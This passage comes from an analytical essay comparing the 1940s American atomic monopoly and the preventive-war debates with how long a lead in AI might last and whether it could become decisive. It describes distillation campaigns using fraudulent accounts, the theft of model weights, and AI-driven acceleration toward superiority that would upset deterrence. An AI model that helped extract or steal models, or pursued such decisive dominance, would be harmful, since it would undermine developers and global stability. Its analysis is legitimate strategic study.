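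This treaty avoided the problem that had blocked agreement in 1946. Neither superpower had to disarm first or open its bomb factories to the other, because the new limits fell on other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping more countries from getting the bomb.

The treaty also shows that an unequal agreement can succeed. It preserved the advantage of the countries that already had bombs, and critics have attacked it for doing so. But the Soviet Union, which had been able to block Baruch's plan, was now among those countries. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be and see a benefit in restraint. If they are right, the holder of a short lead would have difficulty making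 its advantage permanent by treaty, because its main rival has more reason to sign after catching up.

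## Whether to stop the Soviet bomb by force

By 1947 the United States had little hope of ending the atomic race by agreement. It could still have tried to keep its monopoly through preventive war, which means attacking a rival to stop it from becoming stronger. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is meant to forestall an imminent enemy attack.

In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester asked why the Americans did not use the bomb to stop the Soviets from building one. He found few people who publicly argued for doing so, according to Kenneth Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*. The table lists the main proposals. Most of those by officers and officials come from *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), by an army officer who had taught history at West Point.

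| Date | Advocate | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1947 | Bertrand Russell, philosopher | An ultimatum to accept international control or face war |
| January 1946 | General Groves | Destroying the capacity of any unfriendly country to make atomic bombs |
| 1947 | General Orvil Anderson, air force | Treating the building of a hostile force as an act of war |
| December 1947 | Evaluation board for the Bikini atomic tests | Striking first at a country that is preparing an atomic attack |
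| April 1948 | Winston Churchill, leader of the British opposition | An ultimatum to leave eastern Germany or lose Soviet cities |
| April 1948 | Admiral Ralph Ofstie, navy | A preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs |
| 1950 | John von Neumann, mathematician | An immediate attack |
| August 1950 | Francis Matthews, secretary of the navy | A war to force other countries to cooperate for peace |

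The last two proposals came after the first Soviet test, so they could no longer have preserved the monopoly.

### What Russell and Churchill wanted

Russell is the most surprising name on the list, because he later became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons. The philosopher Ray Perkins checked his statements year by year in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994) and found that Russell never publicly called for an attack without warning. In a speech on 3 December 1947, Russell proposed an alliance so powerful that it could tell the Soviet Union to join or face war. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government, provided the war came soon.

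*Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short American Heritage review of a book about von Neumann, puts Russell among those who wanted an immediate attack and quotes a letter he wrote just after Hiroshima. Russell said that the world could be saved only if America went to war with Russia within two years and then established a world empire based on the bomb, but that he "should not dream of advocating" this.

Russell became more pessimistic in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. In March he repeated his call for an ultimatum but did not say whether he thought the Soviets would give in. In May he told Walter Marseille in a private letter that he did not think they would yield without war. Perkins regards this letter as the only time Russell recommended an ultimatum that he expected to end in war.

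That November, after a talk at Westminster School in London, someone asked Russell about Britain's chances of surviving another war. He answered that if Soviet aggression continued, the West could fight before the Soviets had atomic bombs, fight afterwards at a terrible cost, or submit. Newspapers reported this as a call to attack, which he denied. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a communist invention, but in a BBC interview in 1959 he said it was entirely true that he had advocated preventive war. According to Perkins, Russell at first used "preventive war" only for an attack without an ultimatum and later widened the term, partly to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille.

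Another philosopher, Douglas Lackey, thought an ultimatum hardly differs from an attack if it demands that a country give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviets could have kept their form of government and would have lost only the right to arm and make war. Lackey's objection seems stronger, because Soviet leaders were likely to see thorough foreign inspection as a mortal threat. Russell accepted in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

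Churchill also wanted an ultimatum, but over Germany. In April 1948 he told Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, that war would become certain once the Soviets had the bomb. He therefore wanted the West to tell them at once to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or "we will raze their cities". He was sure they would yield. Douglas reported this to Washington in a personal letter, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Under Secretary* (1948). Douglas agreed that only a real show of resolution would deter the Soviets, but wrote that the suggestion had many kinds of practical weakness, including political ones. Churchill was out of office and could not have carried out the threat.

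### Groves, Szilard and von Neumann

Groves came close to recommending preventive attacks in a January 1946 memorandum on the army of the future. He wrote that if the United States were realistic rather than idealistic, it would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. But he was describing what a more ruthless government would do and gave no plan for attacking the Soviet Union. He also expected the Soviets to need many more years to build a bomb.

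Quester also includes the physicist Leo Szilard among the advocates, but the evidence is thin. People cite, for example, a wartime letter in which Szilard argued for rigid control of all uranium deposits, "if necessary by force". He could have meant occupying mines, and the letter does not propose an atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

Von Neumann's position is clearer, although his best-known words are secondhand. He supposedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Life magazine printed the remark in 1957, in an article published after his death, and dated it to 1950. American Heritage mistakenly says that Life quoted it in 1950. The Life article also says he urged an attack before the Soviets could develop a bomb, so he probably held this view during the monopoly, even though the remark dates from after it.

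### From air-power theory to a proposal for the president

Several American officers came to favour preventive war because they believed that no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. Anderson went further in a 1947 report on the air war against Japan, arguing that an enemy commits an overt act of war by building a force intended to destroy America, so destroying that force is self-defence. By this definition, almost any Soviet bomb project could have justified an attack.

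Anderson ran the Air War College from 1947 and lectured there on these ideas. That same year, a writer in the air force's professional journal proposed that bombers fly one-way missions over the Soviet Union, and concluded that the best defence was "the first offense in force". In a classified memorandum to a navy board, Ofstie strongly favoured a preventive war with atomic bombs. He also hinted that the United States might use biological weapons in a surprise attack if it had evidence that the Soviets planned to use theirs.

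The idea came closest to official policy in December 1947. The board that evaluated the Bikini tests, led by MIT president Karl Compton, concluded that only offensive measures would generally be effective against atomic attack. It wanted the United States to revise its traditional definition of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with the paragraphs on striking first in brackets. They wrote that such a change was a political decision for the president, but did not argue against it.

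Forrestal explained in a covering letter that, under the bracketed passages, Congress would redefine aggression and the president would have a duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an attack on the United States. Gentile points out that retaliation normally comes after an attack, so Forrestal was using a more acceptable word for striking first. Still, the board was concerned with a country preparing to attack. It did not recommend bombing the Soviet Union in 1947, when the Soviets had no atomic bombs.

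Gentile argues that preventive war fitted the war plans of 1945 to 1950 because the planners thought much more about winning a war than about deterring one. This usefully corrects later accounts, including Truman's, that project deterrence back onto those years. But a plan to strike hard at the beginning of a war does not show an intention to start one. Perkins confuses the two when he describes the Broiler and Trojan plans as schemes for surprise attack that the Defense Department advocated. Both plans assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war.

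### Why Truman, Kennan and Nitze rejected it

In 1950 Matthews told an audience in Boston that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended attacking the Soviet Union in a newspaper interview, and General Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him from his post. Truman restated his policy against starting a war in a radio address on 1 September, saying that preventive war was a weapon of dictators and that Americans did not believe in it. He repeated his opposition to preventive war in his memoirs.

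George Kennan, the diplomat who developed the policy of containment, had a strategic reason to reject preventive war. He thought the Soviet government wanted to expand but was far more patient than Hitler's, because its leaders believed that history was on their side. If other countries blocked its expansion for long enough, he expected its ideology to lose its hold. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, gives this reasoning as one reason preventive war was never seriously considered. If Kennan was right, a Soviet bomb was dangerous, but Churchill and von Neumann were wrong to believe that it made war inevitable.

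The government gave its fullest answer in the spring of 1950. From February to April, Paul Nitze led the team that wrote a new national security strategy, NSC-68, according to a chapter of the same name in a biography of him. NSC-68 considered four courses, including a deliberate war, which it rejected. It argued that a first strike would do great damage but would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that most Americans would find such a war unacceptable, that many would doubt it was just, and that even more people in western Europe would object. Even winning the war, it argued, would do little to settle the ideological conflict.

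The American stockpile was larger in 1950 than at any time during the monopoly. If a first strike looked insufficient then, it would have looked even less sufficient in earlier years, although by 1950 the Americans also had to consider a few Soviet bombs.

### A model of preventive war

Political scientists explain preventive war as a problem of trust. A declining power may fear that its rival will demand more once the rival is stronger, and the rival cannot make a binding promise not to. The declining power may then prefer war even if the rival concedes everything today.

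A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose everything the two sides dispute is worth 1 today and D over all future years. The leader would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with the lower probability p2. Fighting would reduce the leader's payoff by C and the rival's by R.

If the leader fights now, it expects to get p1(1 + D) − C. If it waits and the rival concedes everything today, it gets 1 at once. Its weaker position later is worth p2D, and it might bargain for up to R more, because the rival would pay that much to avoid a war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2D + R. The leader prefers war now when

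D(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + C + R

The left side is what the leader would lose in the future by letting its advantage shrink. The right side consists of the risk of losing what the rival would have conceded today, the losses from the war, and the better bargain the leader could have got later.

As an invented example, suppose D = 4, p2 = 0.5, C = 0.5 and R = 0.3. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning now, the left side is 1.6 and the right side is 0.9, so the leader prefers war. If its chance is only 60%, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 1.2, so it prefers to wait. It switches from waiting to war at a 76% chance. The leader's own costs can also change the decision. Even with a 90% chance of winning, it would prefer to wait if the war cost it more than 1.2, and losing western Europe would have been a very high cost for the United States.

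Another assumption in the model is that victory settles the dispute permanently. In the 90% example, war is worth 4.0 to the leader and waiting 3.3. If the defeated rival recovers, however, victory might secure only half of the future's value and leave the leader an even chance of getting the other half. War would then be worth 3.1, even without counting the losses from a second war, and the leader would do better to wait. Blackwell reports that Quester, who took the case for preventive war seriously, also doubted that it would have permanently solved the problem of nuclear weapons.

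The model leaves out the possibility that a government may refuse to start a war on moral grounds, whatever it expects to gain, and that it may be wrong about how much time it has. Both mattered a great deal in the 1940s. In 1947 the American stockpile was tiny but growing, and the CIA expected no Soviet bomb until about 1953. Even a planner who favoured preventive war could reasonably have wanted to wait until 1950 or 1951, when the chance of winning would be much better, but the monopoly ended in 1949.

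### Whether the advantage was decisive

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested on the LessWrong forum that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage, but guessed that a two-year lead would not have been. Other participants disagreed about whether the United States had had such an advantage and declined to use it.

Those who doubted an attack would work pointed out that the bombs were few, that the B-29 was slow compared with the new jet fighters, and that the Red Army would have invaded western Europe in reply. One added that the Americans could not have used all their bombs in a first strike without disarming themselves. A participant who disagreed argued that the force of 1948 was small because the Americans had decided not to use it. He thought that if wartime production had continued, a few successful attacks on Moscow and the main centres of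 war production might have made the Soviets surrender, as Japan had.

The military record mostly supports the doubters about the force the United States actually had. The Harmon committee did not expect even a perfectly delivered attack in 1949 to bring surrender. A better-funded programme might have produced enough bombs a year or two sooner, leaving perhaps two years to use them, but only if Truman had decided in 1945 or 1946 to keep a wartime economy and a large army in peacetime.

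Japan is also a poor guide to how the Soviet Union would have reacted. By August 1945 Japan had lost its navy, was under blockade, and had just been attacked by the Soviet Union. In 1948 the Soviets could still have seized countries the Americans wanted to protect. But Stalin did fear the bomb, and he might have given way after losing several cities.

A more limited attack might have aimed only at the Soviet atomic project. In 1948 the project depended on a single production reactor, near Kyshtym, and destroying it could have set the Soviets back by a year or more. But American analysts did not know whether the first Soviet reactors would use graphite or heavy water, and American war plans aimed at cities and ordinary industry. Kyshtym was also more than 2,200 miles from the planned bases in Britain and Egypt, too far for a B-29 to attack and return. Crews could have flown one way, but the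 Soviets would probably have treated the raid as the start of a general war, and they would still have had their scientists, their mines and the stolen American design.

To stop the Soviet bomb permanently, the United States would have needed inspectors throughout the country or an army to occupy it. Neither looked practical. A paper prepared for the Joint Chiefs in February 1946 found no realistic inspection system in sight that could guarantee against secret bomb production. The consultants who designed international control also doubted that inspection alone would be enough. One LessWrong participant argued that inspectors backed by the atomic monopoly could have gone wherever they liked. They could have done so only after a Soviet surrender, and they would still have had to search the largest country in the world.

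Quester's question also applies to threats. The Office of Net Assessment asks why Truman did not simply impose the Baruch Plan by threatening to destroy one Soviet city after another. An ultimatum could have worked without a war if Stalin had given in, as Russell and Churchill expected. But he would have had to accept foreign control over his most secret plants, and he wanted those plants far more than the Turkish Straits or northern Iran. He also probably knew how few bombs the Americans had. Truman never issued such an ultimatum. According to American Scientist, after the Baruch Plan failed, nobody in Washington thought it useful even to negotiate with Moscow about nuclear disarmament.

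On this evidence, the United States probably did not have a decisive advantage that it declined to use. It could have built a force that brought it closer to one, but it would have had to start almost as soon as the Second World War ended, and the force would have been ready only shortly before the first Soviet test.

### Why the United States did not attack

Military weakness alone does not explain American restraint. If it did, there should be records of officials concluding that an attack could not stop the Soviet bomb. The Harmon committee's report does not meet that description, because it studied a war that the Soviets had started and came out only in May 1949. According to the Office of Net Assessment, most officials dismissed preventive war out of hand. They seem to have rejected it before they had good figures on whether it would work.

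The Office of Net Assessment concludes that the most important reason the United States did not attack was moral. Americans believed that they fought only when attacked, and Pearl Harbor had strengthened that belief. Quester reached the same conclusion in his book. The Office also argues that military weakness is an incomplete explanation, because a government that wanted to preserve its monopoly could have built more bombs and kept a larger army. This is a fair point about 1945 and 1946, but by 1948 the weakness was real, whatever its cause.

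The moral objection was mainly to starting a war rather than to killing civilians. The United States had burned dozens of Japanese cities, and the planners of Broiler regarded the suffering of Soviet civilians as a bonus. Pauly (2010) argues in *Containing the Atom* that leading American policymakers, including Nitze, deliberately worked to establish a tradition of not using atomic weapons. That may help explain Truman's caution over Berlin. But Truman was prepared to use the bomb if the Soviets attacked, so his refusal to attack first was probably more important than a general reluctance to use it.

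Truman's statements are the most direct evidence of moral restraint, but they are not conclusive. A president would have condemned preventive war in public whatever he thought of it, and Truman's memoirs appeared long after the country had settled on deterrence. The policy he approved in November 1948 is better evidence because it was secret and still ruled out an American attack.

Allies and voters were also an obstacle. The B-29s needed bases in Britain, so the British government would have had to agree to a war in which its neighbours would probably be overrun. At home, Congress and the public wanted the troops back and taxes cut. The Office of Net Assessment infers from opinion polls and defence spending that Americans did not really give up on cooperating with the Soviet Union until 1948. Before then, Truman would have had to persuade the country to attack a recent ally that had not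 attacked it. The report suggests that he would have needed an incident in which the Soviets looked like the aggressors. The first clear communist invasion came in Korea in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test.

The mistaken forecasts made these obstacles easier to accept, because no decision seemed urgent. The Office of Net Assessment doubts that this explains much, since governments today worry about countries that may be ten years from a bomb. But the belief that there was plenty of time, which had slowed the military build-up, also gave American officials a reason to put off debating an attack. The timing of the debate supports this. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in an article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954, describes how officials came to see atomic superiority as a "wasting asset" that would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He finds that they took preventive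 war more seriously in those years than people later remembered. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) also follows the question as far as 1955.

Those later years also provide a partial test of the explanations. In 1951 the American force was several times stronger than in 1949, while the Soviet Union could still deliver very few bombs. The forecasts no longer suggested plenty of time, and the United States was already fighting a communist army in Korea. Truman still did not attack the Soviet Union. Fear of even a few Soviet bombs may have held him back, and western Europe was still exposed. But that he did not attack in much more favourable military conditions suggests he would probably not have done so in 1948 either, even with a larger stockpile.

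## Would a lead in AI close as quickly?

Beria had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb three months after the Trinity test, but the Soviet Union needed another 46 months to explode one. Its scientists spent most of that time getting uranium, building reactors and making plutonium. A rival in AI could skip some of the equivalent work by copying a finished model, which can't be done with a bomb. But AI can help to build better AI, so the leader might pull further ahead while the rival tries to catch up.

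### Knowing that it can be done

Hiroshima showed Stalin that a bomb was possible, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is nearly enough to work out how to do it. Ord describes how Soviet physicists calculated in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were working on reactors fuelled with natural uranium. They considered other arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, with the uranium spaced out in a lattice.

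An AI company gives its rivals this kind of knowledge whenever it releases a model, and they can also use the model and study how it behaves. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how quickly rivals can catch up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in early 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that this was 130 days after the public could first use a proprietary model that scored as well. The technique that sped up the leading companies' progress therefore gave them a lead of only about four months in released models.

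A demonstration would change rivals' plans less in AI than it did with the bomb. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima, whereas today's AI companies are already trying to build the same things. A leader could also keep its best model to itself and demonstrate nothing, although silence can tip off rivals too. According to Ord, Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals.

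### Stolen models and copied answers

Given the success of Soviet spying, Ord expects an AI developer's key ideas to leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough, even if its security were as good as at Los Alamos. Rivals would then be close behind and the leader would have almost no time to spare for safety, so he concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work. He accepts that only the Soviets spied this successfully, perhaps because communist societies abroad supplied them with recruits, but he guesses that spying will remain very effective.

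The atomic record supports Ord on how fast ideas leak, but not on how close a leak brings a rival to catching up. A leak closes a lead quickly only if the rival already has everything else it needs, and the Soviets had the bomb's design early but still lacked plutonium.

A rival that trails in AI may well lack ideas. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Algorithms are easier to transfer than a plutonium plant because an employee who changes jobs can reproduce them from memory.

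A spy could also steal the finished product. A trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the whole model. The thief then needs only enough chips to run it. But the file doesn't contain the training data or methods, so the thief might struggle to build the next version, and the stolen model would fall behind as the leader improved its own. A stolen model that could do AI research would be far more useful, because it could help the thief keep up.

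Rivals can get part of this benefit without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

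*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, also reports Anthropic's later accusation that operators linked to Alibaba generated over 28 million exchanges in about six weeks in the spring of 2026. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts.

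The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies write that distillation has significantly shortened the companies' development times, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

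It is as hard to say how much time distillation saves as it is to say how much time the atomic spies saved. SCSP recognises that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and points out that test scores do not distinguish these from gains made by copying. Distillation is also limited because the copier has to wait for the leader to release a model, and a company that caught up would have no stronger model to copy.

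The leader can make distillation harder. The agencies recommend that American companies slightly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A company could stop distillation altogether by not selling access to its best model, but it would lose that income.

Overall, copying is the strongest reason to expect a lead in AI to close faster than the atomic one did.

### Chips compared with uranium

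The American government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, much as Groves tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. The Soviets needed only about 200 tons of uranium to start their first two reactors, and they found that much in Germany. An AI developer has no such fixed requirement, because with more chips it can do more training, test more new ideas and run its existing models more.

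The Soviets expanded mines to make up for the uranium they could not buy. Replacing imported chips is harder, because a country has to build extremely complicated factories and equip them with specialised machines. Chip controls will therefore probably hold back a rival for longer than the uranium controls did, although smugglers can get round them and companies can rent computing power abroad.

How much the controls hold back a rival's best model is less clear. SCSP estimates the gap from charts of an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. The best American model was about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023, 3 points ahead in January 2025 and 9 points ahead that November. Chinese companies closed most of the gap even though the controls were in force throughout, but without the controls they might have closed it completely. Distillation probably helped them,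 since the agencies say that DeepSeek used it partly to save on computing.

Much of the controls' effect also doesn't show up in test scores. Two countries may have equally good models, but the one with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies.

### Many rivals instead of one

The Soviet Union started its all-out effort to build an atomic bomb only after the Americans had built theirs, but the companies trailing in AI have been building large models for years. When one company reaches a new capability, its rivals are usually partway there.

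A government could still speed up a follower a great deal. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the three years after making it a top priority as in the three years before. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of the country's annual output. A government alarmed by a rival's AI could find that much money quickly, but it would probably gain less than the Americans did, because AI companies already spend heavily and export controls make some chips hard to buy.

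The number of companies matters too. The agencies name six in China alone, and if one makes a bad technical choice, another may make a better one. By contrast, Germany's bomb project never recovered from its mistake about graphite. The leader's closest rival may be another American company, with no export controls to slow it down. A company's lead over its nearest competitor can therefore be much shorter than its country's lead over China.

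### A lead that could grow by itself

The best reason to expect a lead in AI to last is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

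Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On an index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

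These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, but a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations other than Anthropic pulling away from its rivals: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

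In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works out how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on the computing used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that computing. If computing grows no faster than before, the algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

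Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of improvement ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (chips for experiments)^0.5

With the same chips, improving algorithms three times as fast takes nine times as much labour, and improving them twice as fast takes four times as much. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration kept compounding, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

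Under the same formula, a lack of chips could hold the process back. A company that multiplies its labour by ten without adding chips improves its algorithms only about three times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for those extra chips, AI's share of the speed-up falls from 80% to under half. Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the chips used for research.

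This disagreement affects how long a lead would last. If chips for experiments matter as much as Tadepalli thinks, a rival that stole an AI system that excels at research but had few chips could not make full use of it, and export controls would protect the leader better. Kaplan also considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though algorithms have recently contributed more to progress.

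### What a six-month lag becomes when the leader speeds up

If a leader in AI is six months ahead of a rival and both progress at the same speed, the lead stays at six months. The American atomic lead held roughly steady in this way, since the Soviets were about four years behind at both the first chain reaction and the first test.

Suppose the leader doubles its speed today. After t months, the rival is at level t and the leader is at 6 + 2t, so the leader is 6 + t units ahead.

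| Months from now | Rival's level | Leader's level | Gap in progress | Months since the leader passed the rival's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| 24 | 24 | 54 | 30 | 15 |

After a year, the gap in progress has tripled. At its own speed, the rival would need 18 months to reach the level the leader has at that point. But the lag as Raschka measures it, shown in the last column, does not change for the first six months, because the rival is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. Someone who watched only this number would notice the leader's acceleration six months late.

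Copying changes the result. Suppose the rival distils each new model and so stays six months behind. It then also moves at double speed, and the gap settles at 12 units of progress. If the rival instead steals the weights after a year, it jumps from level 12 to level 30 and the gap disappears. If the leader's speed came from the model, the rival can now speed up too, as far as its chips allow.

The example keeps the leader's speed at twice the rival's, but better models might raise it further, or a shortage of new ideas might bring it back down. METR has measured about one year of acceleration at one company, too little to show which will happen.

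### What outsiders can see

Outsiders already have trouble seeing how fast the leading companies are moving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could believe that progress had been steady apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include the company's unreleased models.

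METR saw those data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

Experts outside the company had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These outsiders underestimated one of the leaders, whereas in the 1940s the leader underestimated its rival. Secrecy makes catching up harder, because a rival that underestimates a leader may start its all-out effort too late, and it can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use.

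AI has no equivalent of the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These figures would help governments judge how fast a leader was moving, but rivals could read them too.

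The lag on released models is currently short. According to Raschka, the best model whose weights anyone could download on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities.

These figures come from a period in which the leading companies sell access to most of their best models and rivals can learn from them, so they are not enough to determine how long a lead would last after transformative AI. A company whose AI could do most of its research would have more reason to keep that AI to itself. Doing so would stop rivals from distilling the AI just as the company's own progress sped up, and their quickest way to catch up would be to steal the weights.

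## Could a lead in AI be used more decisively?

Several obstacles kept the United States from turning its atomic monopoly into dominance, and some would be smaller for a leader in AI.

| Obstacle | The United States, 1945 to 1949 | A leader in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow production | Nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947 | Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes chips |
| Weak delivery | Few bombers, poor bases, and a delay of about 15 days | Software travels over networks, but drones and missiles still need factories |
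| Threats that were hard to believe | Using the bomb meant a general war | Smaller and less bloody threats may be easier to believe |
| Killing on a vast scale | About 2.7 million deaths in one planned attack | Cyberattacks or economic pressure might kill few people |
| No lasting enforcement | Inspectors everywhere, or an army of occupation | AI could do much of the monitoring, if the rival let it in |

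The moral obstacle might shrink less than the table suggests. American officials objected more to starting a war than to killing civilians, and a government with the same scruples might also refuse to launch a large cyberattack. But a president would find it far easier to order a covert operation that killed nobody, and to hide it from voters, than to order the bombing of 70 cities.

### The case for a decisive advantage

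Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. He expects superintelligence to speed up research by doing the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to coalition equipment that was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

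A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress each year. At that pace, a leader would need two or three years to open a gap like the one in the Gulf War, and a six-month lead would amount to about five years of military technology. For six months to produce a 20-year gap, research would have to run at 40 times its normal speed, and factories would have to build the new weapons in the same six months. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do the factory work and the leader's economy to grow by tens of percent a year.

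The Gulf War also shows that a one-sided victory can settle little. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power and water systems. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overturn the nuclear balance. It might have sensors that revealed the position of every missile submarine, or a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. Such a monopoly would be close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

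Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how AI could produce such weapons quickly. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up AI development only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year. The United States did not have enough bombs for 70 cities until 1949, whereas a leader in AI could run a new model on all its existing chips as soon as training ended. The number of chips would then limit how much the model could do, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on how many it has.

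A leader could gain a lot from economic growth without attacking or threatening anyone. It could sell its AI to friendly countries, withhold it from others, and pay for a larger army. But the American economy was already several times the size of the Soviet one in 1945, and Byrnes still could not dictate terms in London.

### What nuclear weapons still prevent

A country has a secure second strike if it can destroy an attacker's cities even after being attacked first. The Soviet Union had no second strike during the American monopoly and could only threaten western Europe with its army. Today Russia and China could both retaliate against American cities. In this respect, a leader in AI would start from a worse position than Truman did.

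The political scientist James Fearon bases his case against a decisive AI advantage on this difference, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally.

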